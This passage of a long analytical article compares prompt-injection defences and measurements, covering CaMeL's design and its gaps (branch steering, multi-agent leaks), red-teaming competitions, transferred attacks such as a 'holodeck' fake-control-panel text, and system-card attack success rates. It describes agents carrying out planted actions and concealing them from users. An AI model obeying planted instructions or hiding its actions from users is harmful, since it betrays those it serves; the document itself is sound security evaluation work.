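To summarise an inbox, the program would fetch the unread messages, pass them to the quarantined model and display the summary. The attacker's hidden paragraph reaches the quarantined model, which may well follow it. But the program contains no search for "confidential" and no command to send mail, and nothing in an email can add either. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only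 on the user's instruction and other trusted information.

An attacker could still tamper with the data. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to an address given in the latest message, the attacker could supply a different address. CaMeL deals with this by tagging each value with where it came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The interpreter checks the tags against a security policy before it calls a tool, and can block an email that would send private data to someone with no right to see it.

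This protection does not depend on how persuasive the planted text is, so it covers the worst attack as well as the average one. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their experiments because their attack was certain to fail in most of the scenarios. A company that runs such a system could say, "Text in retrieved content cannot add an action to the plan made from the user's request." Only the company that builds the harness can make this claim, so OpenAI could make it about one of its own products, but a provider that supplies only a model could not.

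### How CaMeL performs on AgentDojo

When other research teams reran CaMeL, it stopped nearly all attacks but completed few tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, reports an adapted run of CaMeL on the full AgentDojo benchmark in which none of 629 attacks succeeded. CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Rivals have little reason to tune a competitor carefully, but a second team got similar results. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of the benchmark's banking tasks. With policy checks on, it blocked every attack and completed 18 of 48 runs. Turning the checks off roughly doubled the number of completed tasks but let some attacks through.

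Garby and colleagues also show how much of the protection comes from planning alone. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs a tool call or file that would not normally appear in the plan. In the other 47, protection depends on the policy checks, so a deployer who switches them off to get more work done gives up a substantial part of the protection.

### What CaMeL leaves open

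Even with a fixed plan, untrusted content can influence which part of it runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a graphical screen. The planner has to write instructions in advance for many situations, such as a cookie notice appearing, and the quarantined model reports which situation has arisen. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can then trigger a click that the plan permits. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Security policies are little help against it, because a click at a given point can do different things depending on what the screen shows.

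Garby and colleagues found an extreme case by accident. The user's task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies off, the planner wrote a program with a branch for every available tool. The injected text never added to the plan, and didn't have to, because the plan already allowed everything.

The guarantee also does not extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague. The coordinator and the database agent both handled the planted text as data. But the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole message as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. All three agents were running CaMeL with no security policies. Passing data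 between agents in a separate channel fixed this problem. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate over five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channel.

Finally, the interpreter has to be correct. Garby and colleagues describe two ways for secrets to leak past CaMeL's tags. One uses a loop that reruns a blocked program and leaks a little information each time. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and its developers have called formalising it a "crucial direction" for further work. So a claim based on design needs stated conditions, as a measured rate does, though an engineer can check most of these conditions by reading code.

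### Whether the replies hold for 2026 models

Providers can correctly reply that most of the 12 defences were research prototypes, far simpler than the protections around a current commercial model. But Model Armor is a commercial product, and it failed in 90% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search also broke commercial models that had no added defence, only whatever resistance their providers had trained into them. It succeeded in 100% of scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% against GPT-5 Mini.

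The reply is stronger when it concerns how providers train models now. Nasr and colleagues argue, from earlier work on image classifiers, that training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection but that generating new attacks during training can give some. OpenAI describes a similar process for Atlas, in which an automated attacker keeps searching for injections and the company trains new versions of the agent against those that succeed.

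No one has tested whether the 2026 models would resist an attack like the one in the study, whose targets all dated from 2025 or earlier. In a newer test, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 fixed attacks against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, and none succeeded. They warn against reading this as immunity, and GPT-5 Mini's record supports the warning, since it also had a 0% attack success rate before the search began. The transferred attacks in system cards don't answer the question either, because nobody tuned them to the model under test. There is a targeted attack on the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but a single attack on one product doesn't replicate the study.

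A second reply is that attacks take effort, so a lower rate matters even if it never reaches zero. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power and did not study how little would be enough to break each defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more limited attacker, who rewrites each injection six times and learns only whether it worked. Against PIGuard, which had stopped every fixed attack, this attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both figures are well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues found on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the models and scoring also differ, so the gap doesn't measure effort alone.

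Suppose, for example, that an attacker spends $1,000 to develop an injection, places it where 100,000 agents will read it and earns $5 from each success. If it works on 1% of them, the attacker takes in $5,000 and makes a $4,000 profit. At 0.1%, the attacker takes in $500 and loses $500. A provider that cuts the success rate tenfold has prevented this attack without making its agents secure. The same cut does little to stop someone who wants access to one executive's mailbox and will keep trying for a month.

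The effort reply is probably right about the 2026 models, because an attacker facing lower success rates should need more attempts. But how much more effort an attack now takes is unknown. Success rates per attempt don't measure it, and the relevant rate is that of the attacker's best injection, which a provider's average may badly understate. David C suggests logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and may show up in the logs. Logging works less well if the attacker can buy an account and practice on their own copy of the product.

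The third reply is that guarantees by design reduce usefulness too much and cover too few tasks. The reruns of CaMeL support this. Ma and colleagues found it the most effective of ten defences, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of five models. On a computer-use benchmark, the adaptation by Foerster and colleagues kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

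Better models reduce part of this loss of usefulness. When Peters-Gill and colleagues put CaMeL on every agent in a workplace benchmark, task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A stronger model is presumably better at writing a program for data it cannot see. These runs had no security policies, though. Policies reduce usefulness by forbidding steps that some tasks require, and a better planner can't avoid that, so the loss with policies on may not have fallen as well.

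Other designs reduce task success less. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Progent and ROPE lowered task success by at most 7 percentage points and kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of task. Several of those researchers built ROPE, however, and an attack success rate of up to 11% does not guarantee security. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can mark a piece of untrusted data as trusted. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs.

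In both of those runs, the user had told the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it listed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Ma and colleagues observe that people typically use agents this way, leaving details or whole decisions to material the agent finds. A system that tracks where information came from can either forbid the payment or trust the file. If the deployer chooses to trust the file, only the model's own judgement still protects against a forged bill, and the evidence for that judgement is a measured rate.

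## The view that claims should rest on common tests run by outsiders

If a deployer has to rely on a measured rate, it matters who measured it. People who hold a third view accept that a provider's figure can be accurate, but point out that the provider chose the attacks, scenarios and metric, and decided whether to publish. They want an outsider to design one test and apply it to every model, so that a difference between two figures reflects a difference between the models.

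### Why providers' own tests are hard to compare

GPT-5.6, a family of three models that OpenAI released in July 2026, illustrates the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores of 1.000 for both the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra on resisting known attacks through connectors, and 0.999 for Luna, the cheapest. On Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Luna 43.9% of the time. Both figures can be accurate, but a buyer who saw only OpenAI's figure would conclude that planted instructions hardly ever work on Luna.

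The same table gives GPT-5.5 1.000, whereas OpenAI's April card gave it 0.963 on what appears to be the same test. OpenAI says it takes comparison values from recent snapshots of older models, so they may vary slightly between cards. Here, though, practically every failure disappeared. A customer can't tell whether OpenAI improved GPT-5.5 after release or changed the attacks. An outside tester could find out by keeping the attacks fixed and recording the model's version.

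Buyers can't infer resistance from general ability either. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, compared the attack success rates of 13 models with their scores on a benchmark of difficult science questions. The correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and not statistically significant, though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

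### A competition with 464 attackers

Those attack success rates come from a three-week public competition that Gray Swan ran with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least once, and the rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios but used four of them only in a trial round, which the results exclude. In each scenario, the attacker joins a conversation already under way, can read all of it, and controls one piece of outside content. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and has to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

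An attack also had to be concealed, because users tend to read only an agent's final reply, and an attack that shows up there gives them a chance to undo the damage. In most scenarios, a program first checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then scored the final reply on criteria such as whether it gave any sign of the injection.

This requirement greatly lowers the published figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time and hid it in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. Opus 4.5 hid the action in only 23.7% of the cases where it carried it out, so its published 0.5% implies that it did so about 2% of the time. Gemini's published rate is about 17 times that of Opus, but it would be only about 8 times as high if every harmful action counted. The higher figures are probably more useful to a deployer whose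 agent works unattended, since nobody will read the final reply.

The competition was fairer to the models than most comparisons. The website gave each model a random name for each participant, so nobody could single out a particular company. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models. The organisers turned extended thinking off where they could, because some models don't have it, but it stayed on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Three models could not process images, so they were not tested on the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst.

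The absolute rates are less reliable than the ranking. Participants could see how a model responded before submitting an attempt for judgement, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts. The published rate counts unsubmitted attempts as failures. Of the submitted attempts, 12.8% succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, and that the rates do not measure security in real deployments.

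### How attacks transferred between models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 of the successful attacks, at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and ran them against all 13 models and two others. Attacks transferred mostly in one direction. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5.

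Some attacks needed hardly any rewriting. A set of 63 near-identical texts told the model that it was inside a simulation, or "holodeck", and presented a fake control panel. Versions of this text worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the models share a weakness, perhaps from the way developers train them to follow instructions.

Attacks can transfer from one model to another. This supports the case for common tests, because a provider that tests only against attacks on its own models will miss those developed on others. But it also means that whoever assembles a common test can change the result by choosing where the attacks come from. Opus 4.5 would have a perfect score on a test made up of the Qwen3 VL attacks. In the rerun, its attack success rate was 2.5%, on a set in which fewer than 2% of the attacks had originally broken it.

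The ranking also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the weakest model in the competition, but in the rerun its 45% rate was lower than Qwen3 VL's 53% and Nova 1 Premier's 51%. People attacking Gemini directly had presumably found weaknesses specific to it, which mattered less once most of the attacks came from elsewhere.

### The benchmark and its ranking

The benchmark in Anthropic's Opus 5 card came from a later round, in which participants attacked models in 28 new scenarios. They tried to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making unintended payments. After removing duplicates, the benchmark's developers kept 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models, or about 40 per scenario. All the models in the ranking used extended thinking.

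| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | None |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | Unknown |

This is the kind of evidence that supporters of common tests want. Every model faced the same attacks, and most of the differences are too large to come from small changes in method. A buyer can also learn from the ranking that an attacker with 15 attempts was about ten times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5, a comparison that neither provider's separate tests could provide.

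Keeping attacks that transfer well probably makes the test harder for the strongest models, since the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 were also the ones that worked most widely. But an attack can transfer among several weaker models without ever beating a Claude model. The card doesn't give the share of the 1,130 attacks that had originally beaten a Claude model, which would show how far the selection favours Anthropic.

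A common test also becomes less useful as it ages. The Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Anthropic has retired, grew out of an earlier challenge that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in that challenge, of which 62,000 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues plan new rounds every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models, which keeps the test useful but makes results harder to compare over time.

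### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan has since launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks, including indirect prompt injection. iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, reports that the attackers' success rate within 15 attacks was 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The rate for Gemini 4 Carbon was 2.5%, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

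The range is much wider than in the competition. A business choosing between the first and last of these models for an inbox agent would be wrong to consider only price and general ability. But the tracker's 2.3% for Argon and the 2.0% for Opus 5 in July are not a sound basis for ranking the two models. Although both figures allow 15 attempts, the tracker may use different scenarios or attacks.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that open models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. Part of that difference may come from safeguards, because a closed model tested through its provider's public service may have filters in front of it, while an open-weight model has only those its host adds. This is still the right comparison for a deployer who would use each model in that form, but it would be misleading as evidence that developers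 of closed models train them better.

### Why the order of the GPT-5.6 models reverses

OpenAI has also tested the three GPT-5.6 models with GPT-Red, its automated attacker. The indirect tests use scenarios similar to those in the Gray Swan competition. TechRepublic reports average attack success rates that rank the models in the opposite order from Gray Swan's benchmark. OpenAI's older test of search and function calling, where higher scores are better, ranks them in a third order.

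| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | GPT-Red indirect tests, attack success rate | OpenAI search and function calling, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% | 0.910 |
| Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% | 0.946 |
| Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% | 0.897 |

A deployer choosing a cheap model for an email agent would pick Luna based on the GPT-Red figures but avoid it based on Gray Swan's. The differences between models are large in Gray Swan's figures but small in the GPT-Red figures, and without the number of attempts or error margins, a reader can't tell whether the GPT-Red differences are real. The three models may have performed about equally well against GPT-Red and very differently against human attackers.

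The different metrics explain only part of the disagreement between the tests. Sol's attack success rate on a single attempt was 3.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark, close to the 3.77% in OpenAI's test. Luna's rate of 2.94% in OpenAI's test implies at most about a 36% chance of success within 15 independent attempts, below the 43.9% on Gray Swan's benchmark. So Luna was probably easier to attack with Gray Swan's texts than with GPT-Red's, and most of the disagreement is about Luna.

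Training could account for that. OpenAI says in *GPT‑Red* (2026) that it used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the models had already practised against this attacker's style. A small model might learn to recognise that style without becoming much better at resisting injections that people write. This explanation fits the figures, but confirming it would require testing all three models against a second automated attacker.

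Safeguards are another possible explanation. Anthropic's card says that rival models ran on their public endpoints, the services ordinary customers use. OpenAI serves Sol and Terra with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity in sensitive domains such as cybersecurity and can stop an answer. It does not list Luna among the models that have these classifiers. Some of Gray Swan's scenarios involve compromising a computer system, so the classifiers may have stopped attacks on Sol and Terra that would have succeeded against Luna.

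Whatever the cause, the two tests disagreed even though they used similar scenarios. A common test therefore also needs to use the same attacks, or at least the same attacker.

Anthropic's models also rank differently on different tests. Mythos 5 did far worse than Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, but better on Gray Swan's benchmark, at 2.6% against 5.9%. Gray Swan's figures are the right ones for comparing Anthropic's models with OpenAI's. A deployer building a browser agent on a Claude model would learn more from Anthropic's own test, because it is closer to what the agent will do. Common tests are therefore useful for comparing providers, but they do not replace a provider's more specific tests.

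### Whether the models ran under the same conditions

The most obvious flaw in the July ranking is that the rival models' safeguards are unknown, but Anthropic would probably lead anyway. The Claude models ran without safeguards, and if OpenAI's or Meta's models had any, they would presumably have done worse without them. The order among the rival models is less certain, since some may have had more protection than others.

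Models are also at a disadvantage if the attacks were developed against them. Participants in the later round attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro directly and kept the texts that succeeded, so the benchmark includes attacks fitted to that model. Anthropic therefore warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not directly comparable with the others. Models released after the round, such as Opus 5, have an advantage because nobody could look for their particular weaknesses. Opus 5's 2.0% may rise once people attack it directly.

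When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed. They had judged each attack only once per model in the competition, and they recommend repeated trials in future. This variation matters little for the gap between Opus 5 and Luna, but it could easily change the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5, or of Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon.

### How independent the testers are

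Gray Swan makes money from the companies it ranks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers pre-release testing, private attacks by its best contestants and safety training for their models, and promises findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". The company's *Latest News* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. A tester that depends on such customers has a reason not to embarrass them, as a credit rating agency does when the companies it rates pay its fees.

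Gray Swan also has an incentive in the opposite direction, because it sells runtime protection against prompt injection and businesses will buy more of it if they believe that models are easy to hijack. Neither incentive proves that a figure is wrong, but together they make it unwise to call the company disinterested.

Developers also helped shape the competition. Anthropic proposed it and made suggestions on its design, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and frontier laboratories were among the sponsors. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-authored the paper. Anthropic's models performed best. The models had anonymous names, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could have influenced the attackers, but a company that helps design a test may understand better than its rivals what scores well on it.

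The data gives partner laboratories a more lasting advantage. They receive all the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, and can train on them before the next round. Developers outside the partnership have to find those attacks themselves.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, is a senior author of the paper. OpenAI appointed him to its board in August 2024, and he later became chair of its safety and security committee. Anyone who relies on a Gray Swan ranking that includes OpenAI's models should check whether he still holds these positions. All four OpenAI models ranked below Anthropic's and Meta's in the July benchmark, so if the connection influenced the results, it didn't help OpenAI much.

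The tracker has better safeguards against influence. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia but still published a result ranking an Nvidia model last on prompt injection. This is some evidence that partners cannot influence their scores, although outsiders would need the attacks and transcripts to check the result.

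The July ranking is the less independent of the two because Anthropic published it in the card for the model that won. Anthropic writes that "we selected" the 1,130 attacks, so it is unclear whether Anthropic or Gray Swan made the final choice. A stricter version of the third view would require the tester to choose the attacks, run every model and publish the results.

### Government testers

Government bodies are the natural alternative because they sell nothing to the developers. The UK AI Security Institute co-sponsored the competition and helped design its scenarios. It and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advised on the scoring and received the full set of attacks. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it contributed to the method of analysis and will use the data to improve its own measurements. It also argues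 that comparative tests can help users understand the risks of models they might adopt.

But Gray Swan ran the competition, and the two agencies were advisers and co-authors. Their involvement makes a serious error in the method less likely. The results are still not an official rating, and neither agency has used them to certify any of the models as resistant to injection.

Governments also have interests of their own. CAISI, a US agency, reports that an earlier evaluation found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones, but it is not an obviously neutral judge of Chinese products. The competition partly supports its finding, since attackers broke DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it faced. But they did the same to Gemini 2.5 Pro, an American model, which had the highest attack success rate of all the models tested.

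Other outside testers could reduce the dependence on Gray Swan. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. These figures concern help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, so they can't substitute for injection rates, but a similar cost estimate would be very useful for comparing agents.

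### What outsiders cannot reach

Providers can reply that they know their models better than outsiders do and can attack them harder. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 against GPT-Red and human attackers on its own copy of the competition's scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human attackers in 13%. If a provider's private attacker is that much stronger, a public test will miss weaknesses that the provider could have found.

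The comparison shows that GPT-Red is a strong attacker, but the 13% probably understates what a large crowd with prize money can do. In the original competition, participants broke even the most resistant model, Opus 4.5, in 35% of its scenarios, so they must have done better than 13% against GPT-5.1 as well. OpenAI does not say how many people took part in its version or how long they had, and the original competition ran GPT-5.1 with thinking off.

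Getting access to a model without its safeguards is a more serious problem for outsiders, but they have sometimes managed it. Some vendors in the competition normally ran filters in front of their models, and Dziemian and colleagues asked for these to be turned off, which allowed a fairer comparison of the models themselves. This depended on the goodwill of the companies being tested, and a developer that expected a bad result could have refused.

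A provider can also run an outsider's attacker itself. Anthropic tests its models in coding and computer-use environments with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, and can turn its own probes on and off between runs. This solves the problem of access, but the results are still hard to compare with those of other developers. Reflection also lists a Shade test of its Beam model, but Gray Swan advertises automated testing adapted to each customer's policies and products, so two developers that report Shade results could have tested against different attacks in different scenarios.

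## How strong an attacker the figures assume

Anthropic's recent cards report five tests of Claude Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, with extended thinking on and no safeguards. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.19% to 31.5%.

| Test | Who devised the attacks | Model they practised on | Attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-week bug bounty | Human contestants | Opus 4.8 itself, under a hidden name | 0.19% |
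| Gray Swan benchmark | Human contestants | Other models | 0.5% |
| Coding | Shade, an automated attacker | Earlier models | 7.03% |
| Computer use | Shade | Unstated | 7.14% |
| Browser | Professional red-teamers | Unstated | 31.5% |

The tasks differ too, so differences between the attackers explain only part of this range. An attacker is stronger with more tries, more knowledge of the target, a chance to learn from failures, and more skill. The tests differ on all four, which a single percentage doesn't show.

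### What repeated attempts add

If every attempt succeeds with probability *p* and no attempt affects the next, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark, where *p* was 3.1%, the formula gives a 37.6% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, well above the measured 20.0%.

The prediction is too high because the formula uses the same *p* for every scenario. If 10% of attempts succeed in one scenario and none succeed in another, the average is 5%, and the formula predicts a 53.7% chance of success within 15 attempts. The attacker's actual chance is 79.4% in the first scenario and zero in the second, which averages 39.7%. Extra attempts achieve nothing in the second scenario, and many of those in the first come after the attacker has already succeeded.

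The same thing happens with any mixture of scenarios. As *p* rises, each further percentage point adds less to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the average over scenarios can't exceed the formula's value at the average *p* (Jensen's inequality). This limit holds as long as attempts within each scenario are independent. An attacker who learns from failures can exceed it, because *p* rises from one attempt to the next. Gray Swan's benchmark uses a fixed set of texts, so "within 15 attempts" means 15 of those texts and involves no learning.

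The gap between formula and measurement grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for Opus 4.5 of 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula, starting from the 4.7%, predicts 38.2% within ten and 99.2% within 100.

A slightly better model fits all three figures. In this model, attacks can succeed in 63% of the scenarios, with a 7.5% chance per attempt, and never succeed in the rest. It predicts 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0%. Real scenarios won't divide so neatly, but the fit suggests that by the hundredth attempt the attacker has broken nearly every scenario that this collection of attacks can break. More attempts of the same sort would add little, though new kinds of attack could still break more scenarios.

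The 63% for Opus 4.5 most likely covers direct injection and jailbreaks as well as indirect injection, although The Decoder describes these figures simply as prompt injection. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 has two sets of results from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. One covers only indirect injection, and the other adds direct injection and jailbreaks, which raised success rates for every model. In its card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic puts the indirect rate for Opus 4.5 at 16.5% within 100 attempts, after correcting grading errors. If the 63% were also an indirect rate, those corrections would have had to remove about three quarters of the successes. A deployer worried about poisoned emails who relied on the 63% would probably be overstating the benchmark's indirect rate nearly fourfold.

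### Attempt rates and scenario rates

Shade makes 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without safeguards, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. The Sonnet 4.6 figures come from Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5.

| Model | Thinking | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | On | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) |
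| Opus 5 | Off | 0.41% (8 of 40) | 0.39% (1 of 14) |
| Sonnet 5 | On | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.29% (6 of 40) | 6.04% (7 of 14) |
| Mythos 5 | On | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) |
| Opus 4.8 | On | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) |
| Opus 4.8 | Off | 17.44% (38 of 40) | 6.21% (9 of 14) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | On | 12.71% (36 of 40) | 12.0% (6 of 14) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 45.26% (40 of 40) | 14.4% (9 of 14) |

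With thinking on, Opus 5 has almost the same attack success rate in coding and computer use, but the weaknesses behind the two rates are very different. In coding, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, spread over 13 scenarios, with an average of three or four successes per 200 attempts in each. In computer use, 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was 7.5%.

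At that rate, an attacker in the weak computer-use scenario has about a 54% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. In the 13 vulnerable coding scenarios, the average chance of success within ten attempts is at most about 16%. A deployer would want to know whether its product resembles the weak computer-use scenario, but Anthropic doesn't say what the task was.

Finding one vulnerable scenario out of 14 also doesn't show that such scenarios are rare. If the 14 were a fair sample of computer-use tasks, the true share of vulnerable tasks could still be as high as about a third, at 95% confidence.

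The gap between two models can also look different on the two measures. In the browser test without safeguards, attempts against Opus 5 succeeded four times as often as those against Sonnet 5, at 3.70% and 0.93%. But the attackers broke nearly as many of the 129 scenarios with Sonnet 5 as with Opus 5, 9 compared with 11. Most of the gap comes from how often attacks worked in the scenarios they broke, about 43% of the time for Opus 5 and 13% for Sonnet 5. For Opus 4.8 in computer use, thinking even moved the two measures in opposite directions, raising the attack success rate from 6.21% to 7.14% but reducing the number of broken scenarios from nine to seven.

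The attack success rate is the relevant figure for an attacker who gets a single try. The scenario rate is a better guide to an attacker who can keep trying against the same target, but it depends on how many attempts the test allowed. Opus 5's scenario rate was 32.5% in coding and 8.5% in the browser. These figures don't show that the browser is safer, because Shade had 200 attempts per scenario in coding, while the browser attackers had ten.

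Anthropic's older cards label the same two measures differently, as success at one attempt and at 200. The second figure is a scenario rate, so the 78.6% for Opus 4.6 on a desktop means that Shade broke 11 of the 14 scenarios, compared with one for Opus 5.

### What "adaptive" covers

Anthropic classes the coding, computer-use and browser tests as using adaptive attackers, but in the coding test the attacker adapted mostly on other models.

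Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight to improve its attacks. For the coding test, it practised on the 40 scenarios against a set of earlier models, and Anthropic then ran it against the newest models on the same scenarios. This is close to a transferred attack, because Shade had practised on the tasks but not on Opus 5. For computer use, Anthropic says only that the attacker optimised directly against the test cases and mentions no earlier models. Presumably it practised on the model under test, which would make the computer-use figure better evidence of how Opus 5 resists an attacker that has practised on it.

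The difference can be large. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports that professional red-teamers attacked Opus 4.6 in a browser and succeeded in 45.81% of attempts, with at least one success in 80.41% of 148 environments. When Anthropic replayed those attacks on two other models, at least one worked in 55.41% of the environments for Sonnet 4.6, but in only one environment (0.68%) for Mythos Preview.

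Anthropic rightly cautioned that attacks devised against Opus 4.6 might miss weaknesses specific to Mythos Preview. Those attacks broke only one environment when replayed against Mythos Preview. With ten attempts in each environment, at most 0.68% of attempts succeeded. In May, on the newer set of 129 browser environments, the rate for the same model was 5.9%. The newer test may have been harder in other ways, but Mythos Preview was clearly less resistant than the replayed attacks had suggested.

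It is less clear how far the current browser test adapts to its target. Anthropic calls it adaptive and says the environments contain "high-quality attacks" by professional red-teamers, but doesn't say which model the red-teamers were attacking when they wrote them. If it was an older model, the 3.70% for Opus 5 partly measures how well old attacks work on a newer model.

An attacker's knowledge of the target matters separately from practice. Shade was trained on the scenarios, an advantage that a stranger sending an invoice with a hidden injection lacks. Nasr and colleagues found with MELON that knowing how a defence works also helps. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic argues that its attack success rates for computer use probably exceed real ones because the attacker was optimised against Claude, the scenarios were simple and the model could always find the injection. That argument is fair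 for a stranger's first email but applies less to an attacker who has had time to study the product.

### People against an automated attacker

The bug bounty described in Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 comes closest to people attacking the model itself. Gray Swan ran it for a week and offered a prize pool for successful injections in 11 new scenarios covering tool use, coding and computer use. The contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. The Claude models ran without product safeguards, while other companies' models ran as their customers would use them, possibly with safeguards.

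The models' attack success rates ranged from 0.19% to 14.29%. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 tied for the lowest, followed by Sonnet 4.6 at 1.41%, GPT-5.5 at 3.08% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 6.66%. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were not tested because Anthropic had withdrawn them in response to a US export control directive.

These rates are far below Shade's on the same models. The table compares both sets of rates, with thinking on, for the two kinds of task that both tests cover.

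| Model | Coding, bug bounty | Coding, Shade | Computer use, bug bounty | Computer use, Shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.1% | 0.31% | 0.07% | 2.25% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.41% | 7.03% | 0.07% | 7.14% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 12.71% | 0.45% | 12.0% |

The counting rules explain at least some of the gap between people's success rate and Shade's, so the gap alone doesn't show that people are much weaker attackers. Each contestant could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, but every valid failed attempt counted towards the rate. Someone who failed 99 times and then found a text that worked every time would have a success rate of 1%. Shade starts with attacks it has already practised and can reuse any that work. The bounty rate therefore measures how hard it is to discover an attack, while Shade's is closer to how often a prepared attacker succeeds.

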